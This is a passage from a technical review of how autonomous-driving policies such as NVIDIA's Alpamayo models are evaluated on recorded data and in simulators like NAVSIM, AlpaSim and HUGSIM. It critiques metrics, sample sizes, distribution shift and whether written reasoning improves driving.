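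DriveRL's simulator had a related problem. Some road users appear only partway through a recording, and if the policy has driven its car somewhere the human driver never went, one of them can appear right in front of the car or even inside it. No policy could avoid such a crash, so the policy learns nothing useful from the penalty. Xiaomi's team now adds a new road user only if the car is within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of its recorded position and heading, and only if the new road user wouldn't overlap with any other road user.

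This removes impossible crashes, but it may also remove some of the most useful scenes. If DriveRL approaches the van more cautiously than the human driver did and falls 6 metres behind the recorded position, a pedestrian who first appears in the recording at that moment never enters the scene. The policy then gets no credit for slowing down in time.

Simulated traffic can also be too predictable. In DriveRL's standard training, many of the surrounding vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, and the team acknowledges that they don't respond as real drivers do. For real-world deployment, the team has copies of the policy control some of these vehicles instead. This helped only slightly on the nuPlan driving benchmark, which the team attributes to nuPlan using the same rule for its own traffic.

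Pedestrians in DriveRL's training always repeat their recorded movements. They never respond to the car by hesitating, stepping back or waving it on, so the policy can't learn how people on foot react to a car that slows down for them.

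## Measuring driving on recorded data and in simulation

Developers also use simulators to test finished policies, so the simulator flaws that distort training can also distort test results. Simpler tests compare the policy's planned paths with recorded driving and never let the policy drive.

Simulating a drive takes much more computation than comparing a model's output with a recording. The comparison takes one run of the model per scene, while a simulated drive takes one run per step, plus new camera images each time. *FlashDrive* (2026), a paper on speeding up driving VLAs, reports 1,150 milliseconds per step in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator before the speed-up and 463 after it. If the policy plans ten times a second, a 20-second scene takes nearly four minutes at the slower speed, and a suite of 913 scenes takes 58 hours on one machine.

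### Distance from a recorded path

The simplest measure is average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between the planned position and the human driver's position at the same moment:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖p_t − q_t‖

Here p_t is the planned position at time t, q_t is the recorded one, and T is the number of positions. The best-of-six version, which NVIDIA used to compare Alpamayo-R1 with its trajectory-only baseline, keeps only the smallest of six errors:

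minADE_6 = min(ADE_1, …, ADE_6)

Suppose the human driver in the van scene brakes from 40 km/h at 8 m/s² and stops for the pedestrian. The policy proposes one path that brakes almost identically, with an ADE of 0.4 metres, and five that continue at 40 km/h. After 6.4 seconds, those five end 63 metres beyond the stopped car, with an ADE of about 29 metres each. The minADE_6 is still 0.4 metres, the same as if all six paths had braked, even though a car that picked one of the six at random would drive at the pedestrian five times out of six.

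A developer can guard against this by also reporting the error of the path the car would follow and the share of sampled paths that hit something. ADE also treats errors in all directions alike, and neither figure fixes that. Stopping half a metre early is harmless, but passing half a metre further to the right could mean hitting a cyclist.

NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a reference page from August 2026, lists a minADE_6 on difficult samples of 1.22 metres for Alpamayo 1 (the current name of Alpamayo-R1), 0.916 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.911 for Alpamayo 2 Super. The samples may not be the same, since the model card for the first version, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B*, lists 937 of them, while the 2 Super result comes from 1,434. The half-centimetre improvement from Alpamayo 1.5 to 2 Super is too small to matter on a road.

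Small differences in this measure can accompany large differences in driving. When NVIDIA replaced the baseline decoder with flow matching, minADE_6 fell by only 5%, but in simulation the average distance between events that were the car's fault rose from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres. The error ranges are wide (±0.17 and ±0.34), but someone who looked only at the open-loop figure would have expected little change.

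### NAVSIM and game engines

NAVSIM replaces distance from the human path with checks for collisions, road edges and progress. Some developers also use its PDM score as a reward. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, still classes NAVSIM's first version as an open-loop test, because the policy plans once and receives no feedback. In the second version, the policy plans again from images of the scene about four seconds later. NAVSIM's developers rendered these images in advance, from positions near the human driver's, so a policy that has drifted towards the kerb never has to plan from the position its mistake led to.

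The best models now score so close together on NAVSIM that the ranking carries little information. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on the first version of NAVSIM of 93.7 for DrivoR, a planner that scores candidate trajectories, and 94.6 for human drivers. Xiaomi's DriveZero has passed the human score.

CARLA is a driving simulator built on a game engine, and Bench2Drive is a set of test scenes for it. The surrounding traffic reacts to the policy, and the benchmark's results include a driving score and the share of scenes completed. In simulation, unlike in a recording, a test team can make a pedestrian step out from behind a van at an exact distance, then repeat the scene in rain or with a taller van.

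CARLA's streets are computer graphics, so a policy trained on real video may fail because the images look unfamiliar, and one trained in CARLA may succeed because it has adapted to them. Gao and colleagues left CARLA out of their tests because its images and small number of scripted scenes let policies overfit to the simulator.

### Streets rebuilt from video

AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey start from recordings of real drives. They use Gaussian splatting, in which software fits a three-dimensional scene made of many small coloured blobs until images rendered from it match the recorded ones. During a test, the renderer produces camera images from the car's current position and the policy plans a trajectory. A controller turns the trajectory into steering and braking, a vehicle model moves the car, and the renderer produces the next images. The images get worse as the car moves away from the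 recorded path, because the original cameras captured less of the scene from there.

HUGSIM's images are realistic, but its score depends heavily on emergency reactions. Gao and colleagues found that 81% of its scenarios insert extra vehicles, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of these vehicles steers to collide with the policy's car. They also replayed recorded human drives, which can't react to the inserted vehicles, and these scored 0.88 without the vehicles and 0.15 with them. Two models both scored 0.46, although one completed 68% of its turns and the other 51%.

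Gao and colleagues tested one basic skill, turning at junctions, on 269 turns from the three simulators. They counted a turn as failed if the car caused a collision, left the road, stalled, missed the turn or never reached the junction. The table gives the percentage of turns each model completed, next to its score on the second version of NAVSIM.

| Model | NAVSIM | AlpaSim turns | Odyssey turns | HUGSIM turns |
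|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA (world model) | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR (scores candidate paths) | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA (language-based) | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage (camera-only, no language) | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (language-based) | none | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| Gao and colleagues' own policy | 88.7 | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

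The first four models rank in exactly the opposite order on AlpaSim and NAVSIM. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer who chose the model with the highest NAVSIM score would have picked the one that failed 91% of the AlpaSim turns. These models can plan a turn, since 86 to 95% of their plans in NAVSIM's turning scenes succeeded, even under a stricter rule.

The failures appear once a model has to deal with its own small errors. Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to junctions where a model had previously succeeded. Depending on the model, a fifth to a third of the turns then failed. An uncorrected 4-degree error moves the car about a metre sideways over 15 metres, enough to reach a kerb. When the researchers corrected the heading of the plans in failed turns, about half succeeded. NAVSIM can't reveal this weakness because its tests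 start at or near positions that the human driver reached.

Each model also did best on the simulator its developers had used. The five models that had such a simulator completed an average of 64% of turns on it, compared with 36% on the other two. Gao and colleagues' own policy has the same advantage in AlpaSim, where they trained it. A safety case therefore needs results from at least one simulator that the developer did not use for training or for choosing between versions.

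### Alpamayo-R1's 75 scenes

The main evidence that written reasoning improves closed-loop driving comes from NVIDIA's test of Alpamayo-R1 in AlpaSim. The baseline was a model trained on the same clips to output only trajectories. NVIDIA chose 75 difficult 20-second scenes with dense traffic and many interactions. Other road users repeated their recorded movements. Each simulation stopped at the first close encounter or when the car left the road. NVIDIA discarded events that occurred more than 4 metres from the recorded path because poor rendering might have caused them.

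| Measure | Trajectory only | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| Kilometres between at-fault events | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

NVIDIA has published conflicting summaries of this table. In the first version of the paper, it reported 35% fewer off-road events and 25% fewer close encounters, which matches the table. The abstract of the current version and NVIDIA's August page give 35% for close encounters, but the current version's table and main text still support the original claim. NVIDIA's catalogue card for Alpamayo 1.5, *alpamayo 1 5 10b*, also has the original percentages, with a leftover note to update them for the 10-billion-parameter model, so they probably describe a smaller model than the one developers can download.

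In 75 scenes, a drop from 4% to 3% is less than one scene, so the test provides no real evidence about close encounters. The off-road result is stronger, dropping from about 13 scenes to about 8. If the ± figures are standard errors, that difference is about 1.7 times its standard error, which is encouraging but could still be chance. The at-fault distance didn't change.

The last two rows are also hard to reconcile with the first two. NVIDIA says that the at-fault score excludes only rear-end encounters. In the baseline, off-road events outnumbered close encounters by about four to one, so excluding every close encounter would increase the distance between events by only about a quarter. The distance more than doubled, so the rates and the distances can't be based on the same events.

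Both models were tested under the same rules, so a rule biases the comparison only if it affects one model more than the other. The 4-metre exclusion could easily cause such a bias. On a narrow street, the car may leave the road after drifting less than a metre, and the event is counted. On a road where the car would first have to cross a neighbouring lane, it is more than 4 metres from the recorded path before it reaches the edge, so the event is excluded. A model that makes fewer but larger errors would look safer than it is.

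NVIDIA's description also does not make clear whether the 4 metres are measured to the nearest point on the recorded path or to the recorded car's position at that moment. If it is the second, a policy that brakes at 8 m/s² where the human driver kept going reaches the limit after one second, and nothing that happens afterwards is counted. In 100 AlpaSim scenes, *FlashDrive* reports a maximum distance from the recorded path of 20.0 metres for the original model and 22.4 metres for the faster one, both well over the limit.

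Neither model received a route, so a policy might reasonably go straight at a junction where the human driver turned left. The exclusion would then cover most of the remaining drive.

Replayed traffic can penalise caution with rear-end collisions, but it can also make a policy look better than it is. If the recorded driver slowed to let a cyclist in, the replayed cyclist pulls in at the same moment, and a policy that happens to be further back has no conflict to resolve. The 20-second scenes also hide some failures, because a car at 40 km/h covers only 222 metres in that time, seldom enough to reach a second junction.

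Alpamayo-R1 also takes longer to plan because it reasons, needing 99 milliseconds per plan compared with 29 for the baseline. NVIDIA says AlpaSim can add an artificial delay, but the description of this test doesn't mention one. If the simulator waited for each plan, the test didn't measure how the extra time would affect driving.

### Scores on about 900 scenes

NVIDIA later tested its released models on a larger public set of rebuilt scenes. The AlpaSim score is again the average number of kilometres between events, which include leaving the road and close encounters.

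| Model | AlpaSim score | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 910 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | not stated separately |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 913 |

On its August page, NVIDIA attributes the figure of 910 scenes to a third-party article and says the correct number is 913. But NVIDIA also gives 910 in its model card for Alpamayo 1, so the two figures may each be correct for a different model.

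These results don't show that Alpamayo 2 Super drives better than Alpamayo 1.5, although it has more than three times as many parameters. The difference between 1.37 and 1.50 is 0.13, which is less than its standard error of √(0.10² + 0.13²), or 0.16, if the two results are independent. Comparing the two models scene by scene might reveal a smaller improvement, since both would be tested on the same difficult scenes.

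The increase from 0.73 to 1.37 is far too large to be noise, but its cause is unclear. Alpamayo 1.5 has a newer language backbone and was trained with reinforcement learning after supervised training. The simulator also changed around the time of the 1.5 release, when NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* announced higher-quality rendering in AlpaSim. The August page still lists the 0.73 from Alpamayo 1's card, so NVIDIA may not have retested the older model with the improved rendering.

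The error of ±0.01 for Alpamayo 1 is also suspiciously small. For a rate based on N independent events, the relative error is about 1/√N, so an error of 0.01 on 0.73 would take more than 5,000 events. The test had 910 scenes, each stopping at the first event, so it could record at most 910. The ±0.01 probably covers only how much the score varies when the same scenes are rerun, and omits the uncertainty from testing only these scenes.

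Even the best score, one event every 1.5 kilometres, would mean about seven events in a 10-kilometre trip. This doesn't predict a crash rate, because the test scenes are harder than an ordinary trip and a close encounter isn't always a crash. But these models are still very far from the millions of miles in the safety targets for driverless cars.

A single score can also rise while the most serious outcome gets worse. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) tested a method that helps Alpamayo 1.5 choose among eight candidate paths. In 100 AlpaSim scenes, the average score and progress improved and the car left the road less often, but collisions increased slightly. A developer with separate limits for each type of harm would have to reject the method or show that the increase in collisions was noise.

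Public competitions handle some of these problems. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim. E2E Closed Loop Challenge* keeps its test scenes private, which makes it harder to train on them, and publishes a safety measure beside the main score. According to *Lao Siji* (2026), a report on an adapted lane-keeping model, the main score comes from item response theory, a method developed for exams. In its simplest form, a policy of ability θ passes a scene of difficulty b with probability

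P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A policy whose ability is one unit above a scene's difficulty passes that scene 73% of the time. This scale lets the organisers estimate ability from scenes of unequal difficulty, whereas a simple pass rate would depend on how many easy scenes they included. But nobody can convert ability into a measure that a safety engineer can use, such as injuries per million miles.

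### A small policy without language

KE:SAI ranks a 68-million-parameter policy above Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. The policy has no language model and was trained only by imitation. The conditions were quite different, with some favouring the smaller policy and others favouring the Alpamayo models.

| | KE:SAI's policy | Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera input | One front camera, now and one second earlier | Four cameras by default, four frames from each |
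| Route | Optional points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead | Text directions, added in 1.5 |
| Driving data | About 1,800 hours, all public | 80,000 hours, private |
| AlpaSim's training scenes | About 7 hours | Not listed |
| Reinforcement learning | None | Yes, for 1.5 |

Alpamayo had far more data and a wider view, but KE:SAI's policy could receive a more precise route. A point 40 metres ahead marks the exit of a junction much more exactly than the words "turn left". This advantage is substantial, because route information reduced path error more than reasoning did in NVIDIA's experiments. Route points may explain some of KE:SAI's lead in AlpaSim, though they wouldn't help the policy detect a pedestrian.

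The 7 hours of AlpaSim training scenes, about 1,260 clips of 20 seconds, make up only 0.4% of the training data, but they come from the same collection as the test scenes. Accounts differ on how much AlpaSim material the model has used. KE:SAI releases its policy under the name py123d_garage, which *Lao Siji* describes as a model that the challenge organisers trained further in AlpaSim. Gao and colleagues write that their "garage" model had not been exposed to AlpaSim's scenes before. These may be different versions, and KE:SAI says its comparison used no closed-loop training.

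If Gao and colleagues' "garage" is a version of the same policy, their turning test is a partial check by a team outside NVIDIA and KE:SAI. Alpamayo 1.5 completed more turns in AlpaSim (66% to 54%), while garage completed more in Odyssey (41% to 28%) and HUGSIM (51% to 42%). The 95% intervals overlap in all three simulators, so neither is clearly ahead. In HUGSIM, Alpamayo 1.5 stalled more often (30% of turns to 17%), while garage left the road more often (22% to 17%). Stalling in a junction usually gives other people more time to react than mounting the pavement does.

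KE:SAI's result shows that a policy can do well in AlpaSim without written reasoning, 10 billion parameters or a private fleet. Measuring what reasoning adds to Alpamayo requires testing the same model with and without it, which NVIDIA did in 75 scenes. Alpamayo had fewer off-road events with reasoning, but its at-fault distance didn't change. Together, the two results are weak evidence that written reasoning improves driving in simulation.

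Reasoning could still help in rare scenes, such as a flooded road with a handwritten sign. AlpaSim hardly tests these, because most of its rebuilt scenes come from ordinary recorded drives, where keeping to the lane and leaving a safe gap are enough. A fair test would use a few hundred rare scenes, give every policy the same route, and run the same network with reasoning on and off.

### Checking the simulator against the road

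A simulator result is useful for a safety case only if a policy that does well in the simulator also does well on the road. Replaying recorded human drives is an easy first check, because those drives ended safely in reality. In Gao and colleagues' turning test, the replayed drives passed every turn in AlpaSim, but only 89% in Odyssey and 88% in HUGSIM. All the failures in Odyssey were for leaving the road. Some of the cars may have clipped a kerb, but errors in the simulator's map or position data could produce the same result. A policy's failure rate in such a simulator includes some failures that the policy didn't cause.

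A team can also check the rendered images by running the policy on a recorded frame and on its rendered copy, then measuring how much the planned path changes. This tests the rendering only along the recorded path, where it is best. *OPTED* (2026), which describes a method for training policies in AlpaSim, trains one version as a control on recorded drives with AlpaSim's rendered images, without letting the policy drive. If that version also improves, some of the gain from closed-loop training comes merely from getting used to the images.

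Developers also compare simulators with each other. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a world model that generates camera images as the car drives. The paper tested four policies in 501 scenes, first with AlpaSim's usual renderer and then with OmniDreams, and the policies ranked in the same order by total incidents with both. The sample is narrow, because three of the four policies were Alpamayo 1.5 with one, two or four cameras. Four policies would also rank in the same order by chance one time in 24.

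The paper assumes that simulated drives stay close to the recorded path, so it treats the usual renderer as a good guide to behaviour on the road. This assumption is reasonable for successful drives but weakest for failures, because a car that is about to leave the road has often already left the recorded path.

Evidence from real roads is scarcer. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car on city streets without human intervention and concluded that the improvements from simulation carried over. But the paper gives no distance, number of trips or results for the trajectory-only baseline, so the road test can't confirm that reasoning improved the driving.

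NVIDIA's Sim2Val project measures the link more directly. NVIDIA says that adding AlpaSim drives to its road evaluation reduced the variance of important real-world measures by up to 83%. A standard way to achieve this is a control variate. Engineers simulate the same drives that the car made on the road, plus many more, and adjust the road average:

adjusted average = R − c·(S_same − S_all)

R is the average result on the road, S_same is the simulated average for the same drives, and S_all is the simulated average for the larger set. If the road drives were unusually easy, S_same looks better than S_all, and the formula corrects R for this. With the best choice of c and a very large simulated set, the variance of the corrected estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance of R, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results.

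If Sim2Val works this way, an 83% reduction requires a correlation of about 0.91 and makes each road drive as informative as nearly six would be without it. A correlation of 0.5 would give a reduction of only 25%. NVIDIA reports 83% as a maximum, so other measures improved less.

With this method, a poor simulator does little harm, because a low correlation leaves the estimate close to the road average. But engineers have to estimate the correlation from real drives in which the outcome varied. They can do that for hard braking or distance from the lane centre, which vary on every trip. If the test cars have never hit a pedestrian, the road data contain no variation in that outcome, so engineers can't calculate a correlation for it.

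## Testing conditions the policy was not trained for

Most of the recordings and rebuilt scenes in these tests come from ordinary driving, much like the training data. A good score on them doesn't show how the policy drives in an unfamiliar city, with a dirty lens, or from a position its own mistake put it in. These are different kinds of distribution shift, and each needs its own test. They also need different remedies. For example, more recordings of fog won't help a policy that drifts out of its lane.

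| What differs from training | Example | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Place and traffic rules | Traffic drives on the left | Keep whole cities out of the training data and test there |
| Weather and light | Low sun shines from behind the pedestrian | Add glare or fog to clear frames and compare the planned paths |
| Cameras | A new car model has its camera 20 cm lower | Render the same scene from the new position |
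| Rare events | A scooter falls over in front of the car | Search a large fleet's logs for such events and keep them out of training |
| Other people's reactions | The driver behind closes up when the car hesitates | Use simulated traffic that responds to the car |
| The policy's own errors | The car is 30 cm too far left | Start the simulation from a displaced or rotated position |

The effect of driving in a new place is hard to isolate. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one planner design on two collections of drives. On nuReasoning's rare scenes, a version trained on NAVSIM's data scored 52.6 out of 100, against 65.0 for one trained on nuReasoning's. On NAVSIM, the version trained on nuReasoning's data scored 72.7, against 82.0 for the one trained on NAVSIM's. Scores were roughly 10 points lower on unfamiliar data in both cases, but the collections also differ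 in their cameras, the difficulty of their scenes and their scoring. Waymo's collection of rare scenes, which Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WOD-E2E*, comes closer to isolating the effect of place because some of its cities appear only in the test set.

To test how a driving policy interacts with other road users, engineers need simulated traffic that responds to it. NVIDIA now includes learned traffic agents in AlpaGym. But if those agents learned from how people react to human drivers, they may respond unrealistically to an unusually hesitant robotaxi.

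### How small errors grow

Suppose a policy adds 2 centimetres of sideways error every second, even from the centre of its lane. It also steers poorly from off-centre positions, so any error it already has grows by 20% a second:

e_next = 1.2·e + 2 cm

The car is 52 centimetres off after 10 seconds and 3.7 metres off after 20, about the width of a lane. A second policy makes the same new error but removes 20% of the existing one each second:

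e_next = 0.8·e + 2 cm

Its error never exceeds 10 centimetres. An open-loop test starts every plan from the human driver's position, where e is zero, so both policies show the same error of 2 centimetres over the first second.

Short simulations can also hide the problem. If the error grows by 10% a second, the car is 1.1 metres off at the end of a 20-second scene, which may not cause a crash on a wide road, but it would be 8.9 metres off after 40 seconds. A team can measure the growth directly by starting the simulated car 10, 20 and 40 centimetres from the lane centre and recording the error one second later.

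### Shortcuts that work in the recordings

A network can fit its training data by learning a rule that fails on the road. KE:SAI identifies the car's own speed and the points that mark its route as two inputs that make such shortcuts likely.

The speed shortcut is the copycat problem, in which a network learns to repeat what the car did a moment ago. If a recorded driver brakes for a pedestrian for three seconds, at ten decisions a second, the recording contains 30 braking decisions. A network that repeats the previous action gets 29 of them right and misses only the one that started the braking. It also gets nearly all steady driving right, which makes up most of the data. Training therefore has little error left to correct, and the network learns little about the pedestrian.

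On the road, the car's recent motion comes from the policy itself. When the car ahead slows down, the policy has no human braking to continue, so it keeps its speed and brakes too late.

Open-loop tests can reward a policy for extrapolating the car's past motion. Xu and colleagues note that on nuScenes, simple extrapolation scores well without any camera images. Their own test may have a milder form of this weakness. It gives the policy four seconds of past motion, and the labellers choose a frame in which the car has already begun to react. This choice is meant to avoid a bias from the motion history, but the history may then contain the start of the manoeuvre.

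To test whether a policy copies its past motion instead of responding to the scene, engineers can keep the images and change the speed history so that the car appears to have been braking already. They can then restore the history and erase the pedestrian from the images. If the planned path changes with the history but not when the pedestrian is removed, the policy is copying. In closed-loop tests, they can have the car ahead brake after a long stretch of steady driving and measure how long the policy takes to respond.

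Policies can also fail by relying too much on route points. In the recordings, these points always lie on the road that the driver took, so a policy can remove much of its training error by steering towards them, with little need to interpret the images. KE:SAI reports that such policies steer towards a point even when it lies off the road, as it could if roadworks have made the map out of date. A tester can check for this by moving one point onto the pavement, leaving the images unchanged and seeing whether the policy's path stays on the road.

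To discourage the policy from relying too heavily on speed and route points, KE:SAI adds these inputs late. The network first learns to detect objects and road layout without either input. It then receives the speed and learns to drive, still without route points. Training adds the route points only in the last stage, when the image-processing part no longer changes. Even then, it drops each of the three points with a probability of 91%, so about 75% of the examples (0.91³) contain none. The policy therefore has to drive from the images and use the points mainly to choose a branch at a fork.

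The policy also receives an image from one second earlier. Without it, the policy could not tell how other vehicles are moving and would tend to rely on its own speed again. KE:SAI found that, with the same amount of computation, adding the route points late worked better than supplying them from the start. This recipe produced the small policy that outranks Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, but the ranking doesn't show how much adding the route points late contributed.

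### A collection of rare events

Waymo built the WOD-E2E dataset by searching its driving logs for 11 kinds of scene, such as cyclists losing control, emergency vehicles blocking the road and animals on it. In one sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the sample. The full dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, of which 1,505 are for testing.

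A rare scene often has several acceptable responses, so human raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10, and the policy's path earns points for being near one of them:

score = s · 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' score for the reference path, and m is the larger of the policy's forward and sideways distances from that path, each divided by a tolerance. The policy gets the best result from the three reference paths, averaged over the positions at three and five seconds, and no score falls below 4.

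The tolerance is wide for a safety measure. At 40 km/h, it is 4 metres forwards at three seconds and 7.2 metres at five seconds. If the raters gave 10 to a path that stops just short of a pedestrian, a path that stops 3 metres further on also gets 10. The policy receives the best of the three results, so this would happen even if the raters had given that exact path a 2 for hitting the pedestrian. The minimum score is 4, so a wrong turn and a collision can get the same mark.

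| Model | Design | Rater score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Language reasoning, RL with the rater score as reward | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion planner | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Language reasoning, no RL | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion planner | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Language reasoning, RL with path error as reward | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small network without language | 7.543 |

A language-based model ranks first, but the two diffusion planners rank above AutoVLA, and one of them also ranks above HMVLM. The models were trained on different data, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

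### Whether language helps in rare scenes

Hu and colleagues, like NVIDIA, expect language to help in rare scenes. Huang and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of this, because they changed only the labels and kept the model, clips and training procedure fixed.

Their 20,000 clips come from the logs of Motional, a self-driving company. A Gemini model rated the difficulty of candidate clips from 1 to 10, and human experts checked those rated 5 or higher. An unusual object was not enough for inclusion, since it also had to make the car brake, yield or otherwise change its behaviour. The planning score multiplies two safety measures by a weighted sum:

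score = NC × DA × (0.3·EP + 0.2·Comf + 0.5·HL)

Four of the metrics cover collisions (NC), staying on the road (DA), progress (EP) and comfort (Comf), much as in NAVSIM's score. HL measures similarity to the human driver's path.

| Labels used in training, besides the human path | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.0 |
| Where objects are and how they move | 70.6 |
| The driving decision and its reasons | 70.9 |
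| Both of these, plus the risks of alternative actions | 73.1 |

All four versions planned without writing any text. Reasoning labels clearly improved planning, but descriptions of objects helped about as much as explanations of decisions, so much of the benefit may come from richer training information of any kind. A separate version that wrote its reasons before planning scored 70.2, slightly below the comparable version that didn't. It also took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2, and a car at 40 km/h travels 19 metres in 1.7 seconds.

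In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested public models on rare scenes without training them on those scenes. Their collection has 1,000 scenarios, including accidents, road closures and overtaking at over 100 km/h. A path scores 10 points if it is like an expert's, 7 if its speed is wrong, 4 if it ignores the instruction, 1 if it leaves the road and 0 if it ends in a crash, with small deductions for discomfort.

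| Model | Reasons before planning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.7 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.1 |
| UniAD | No | 3.3 |
| DMAD | No | 3.5 |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.9 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Yes | 5.1 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better, although AutoVLA scored below two planners that don't reason. When they blocked the Alpamayo decoders' access to the written reasoning, the scores rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2 Super, so the text can't explain these models' lead. Their training data is a more likely cause, since Alpamayo 2 Super was trained on about 115,000 hours of driving.

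Together, these results support training a model on reasons but not having it write them while driving, though all the tests are open-loop. NVIDIA's comparison of small models trained with and without reasoning traces can't separate the effect of training on reasons from the effect of writing them, because NVIDIA didn't test the trace-trained model with its text switched off.

### Why a reasoning score is not a driving score

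NVIDIA's benchmark for unfamiliar situations grades the reasoning text a model writes. In the company's own table, GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scores 0.502, ahead of Alpamayo 2 Super at 0.433 and Alpamayo 1.5 at 0.414. NVIDIA lists path error and closed-loop results separately and gives none for GPT-5.5. The ranking doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 would drive better, because the score doesn't measure whether a model can place a car within half a metre at the right moment.

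The gap between answering questions and planning also appears in Huang and colleagues' tests. After training on driving questions, one 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 92% of the multiple-choice questions about motion. But when it predicted road users' paths over the next five seconds, none of its predictions was, on average, within a metre of the real path.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would have driven on if the traffic light had been red, and separately measured each model's path error. The correlation between accuracy on the questions and path error was −0.1. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model underlying Alpamayo 1.5, answered best but came fifth on path error, while the model with the most accurate paths came seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs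 from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate link, but it does show that a developer can't use one score in place of the other.

### Whether reinforcement learning helps

Poutine used reinforcement learning and came first in the Waymo results, which seems to favour the method. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the test. But Poutine's reward was the test score itself, so its lead could partly come from learning features of the raters' scoring formula, such as its generous tolerance. AutoVLA, whose reward was path error, scored below HMVLM, which used no reinforcement learning.

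Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general models underlying them and found that driving training had lowered accuracy on causal questions by 2 to 34 percentage points. They attribute the differences to reward design. Accuracy fell most where rewards tied reasoning to trajectories from familiar scenes, and least where rewards graded answers separately.

The comparison covers all of the driving training, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Alpamayo 1.5, which lost the most question-answering ability, answered 37% of questions correctly, below the 46% expected from random guessing. The scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong, so some of that loss may come from how it formatted its answers. OpenREAD lost the least but was a worse planner, with an average path error of 3.97 metres, against 1.31 for Alpamayo 1.5.

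None of these comparisons tests the same model before and after reinforcement learning on the same unfamiliar scenes. Until someone runs that test, developers can't assume that reinforcement learning makes a policy more or less robust. DriveZero's mixed results with extra scenes suggest that the choice of practice scenes probably matters as much as the algorithm.

### Corrupted and misleading images

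Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, added four kinds of damage to driving images. They overlaid a bright spot for glare and a patchy white haze for fog, smeared the image sideways for motion blur, and blurred two to four oval patches to imitate a dirty lens. The table gives the percentage of 1,117 questions about the scenes that each of five models answered correctly. With a sample of this size, differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

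| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma4 | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| DriveFusionQA | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |

Glare harmed three of the models most, while a dirty lens harmed Alpamayo 1.5 most. A single average robustness score would hide that difference. DriveFusionQA did slightly better with damaged images, which suggests that it relied little on them. On questions from French driving-theory tests, image damage hardly affected any of the models. They may have coped with the damage or answered from general driving knowledge. Testing them without the images would distinguish these explanations.

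An image-enhancement method raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy by 3 to 9 points on this question set, with both clean and damaged images, but lowered it by 1 to 4 points on questions about distance and motion. A developer who adopted the method because of the first result might make the policy worse at judging a closing gap.

Tests of planned paths can be misleading for a similar reason. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), moderate darkening raised one model's average path error only from 0.39 to 0.40 metres. The model could be good at seeing in the dark, but a policy that continued the car's recent motion would also be unaffected. The paper's remedy halved path error on average across the corruptions tested and reduced collisions by 31%. However, it adapts the model to part of the test data beforehand, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle corruptions it hadn't encountered.

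Robots acting in closed loop can fail much more severely. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates in simulated robot tasks fell from 90% to as low as 2% under common image faults. A network that repaired the images restored most of the lost performance. The figures don't apply directly to driving, which is a different task from grasping an object, but they are a good reason to repeat driving tests with damaged images in closed loop.

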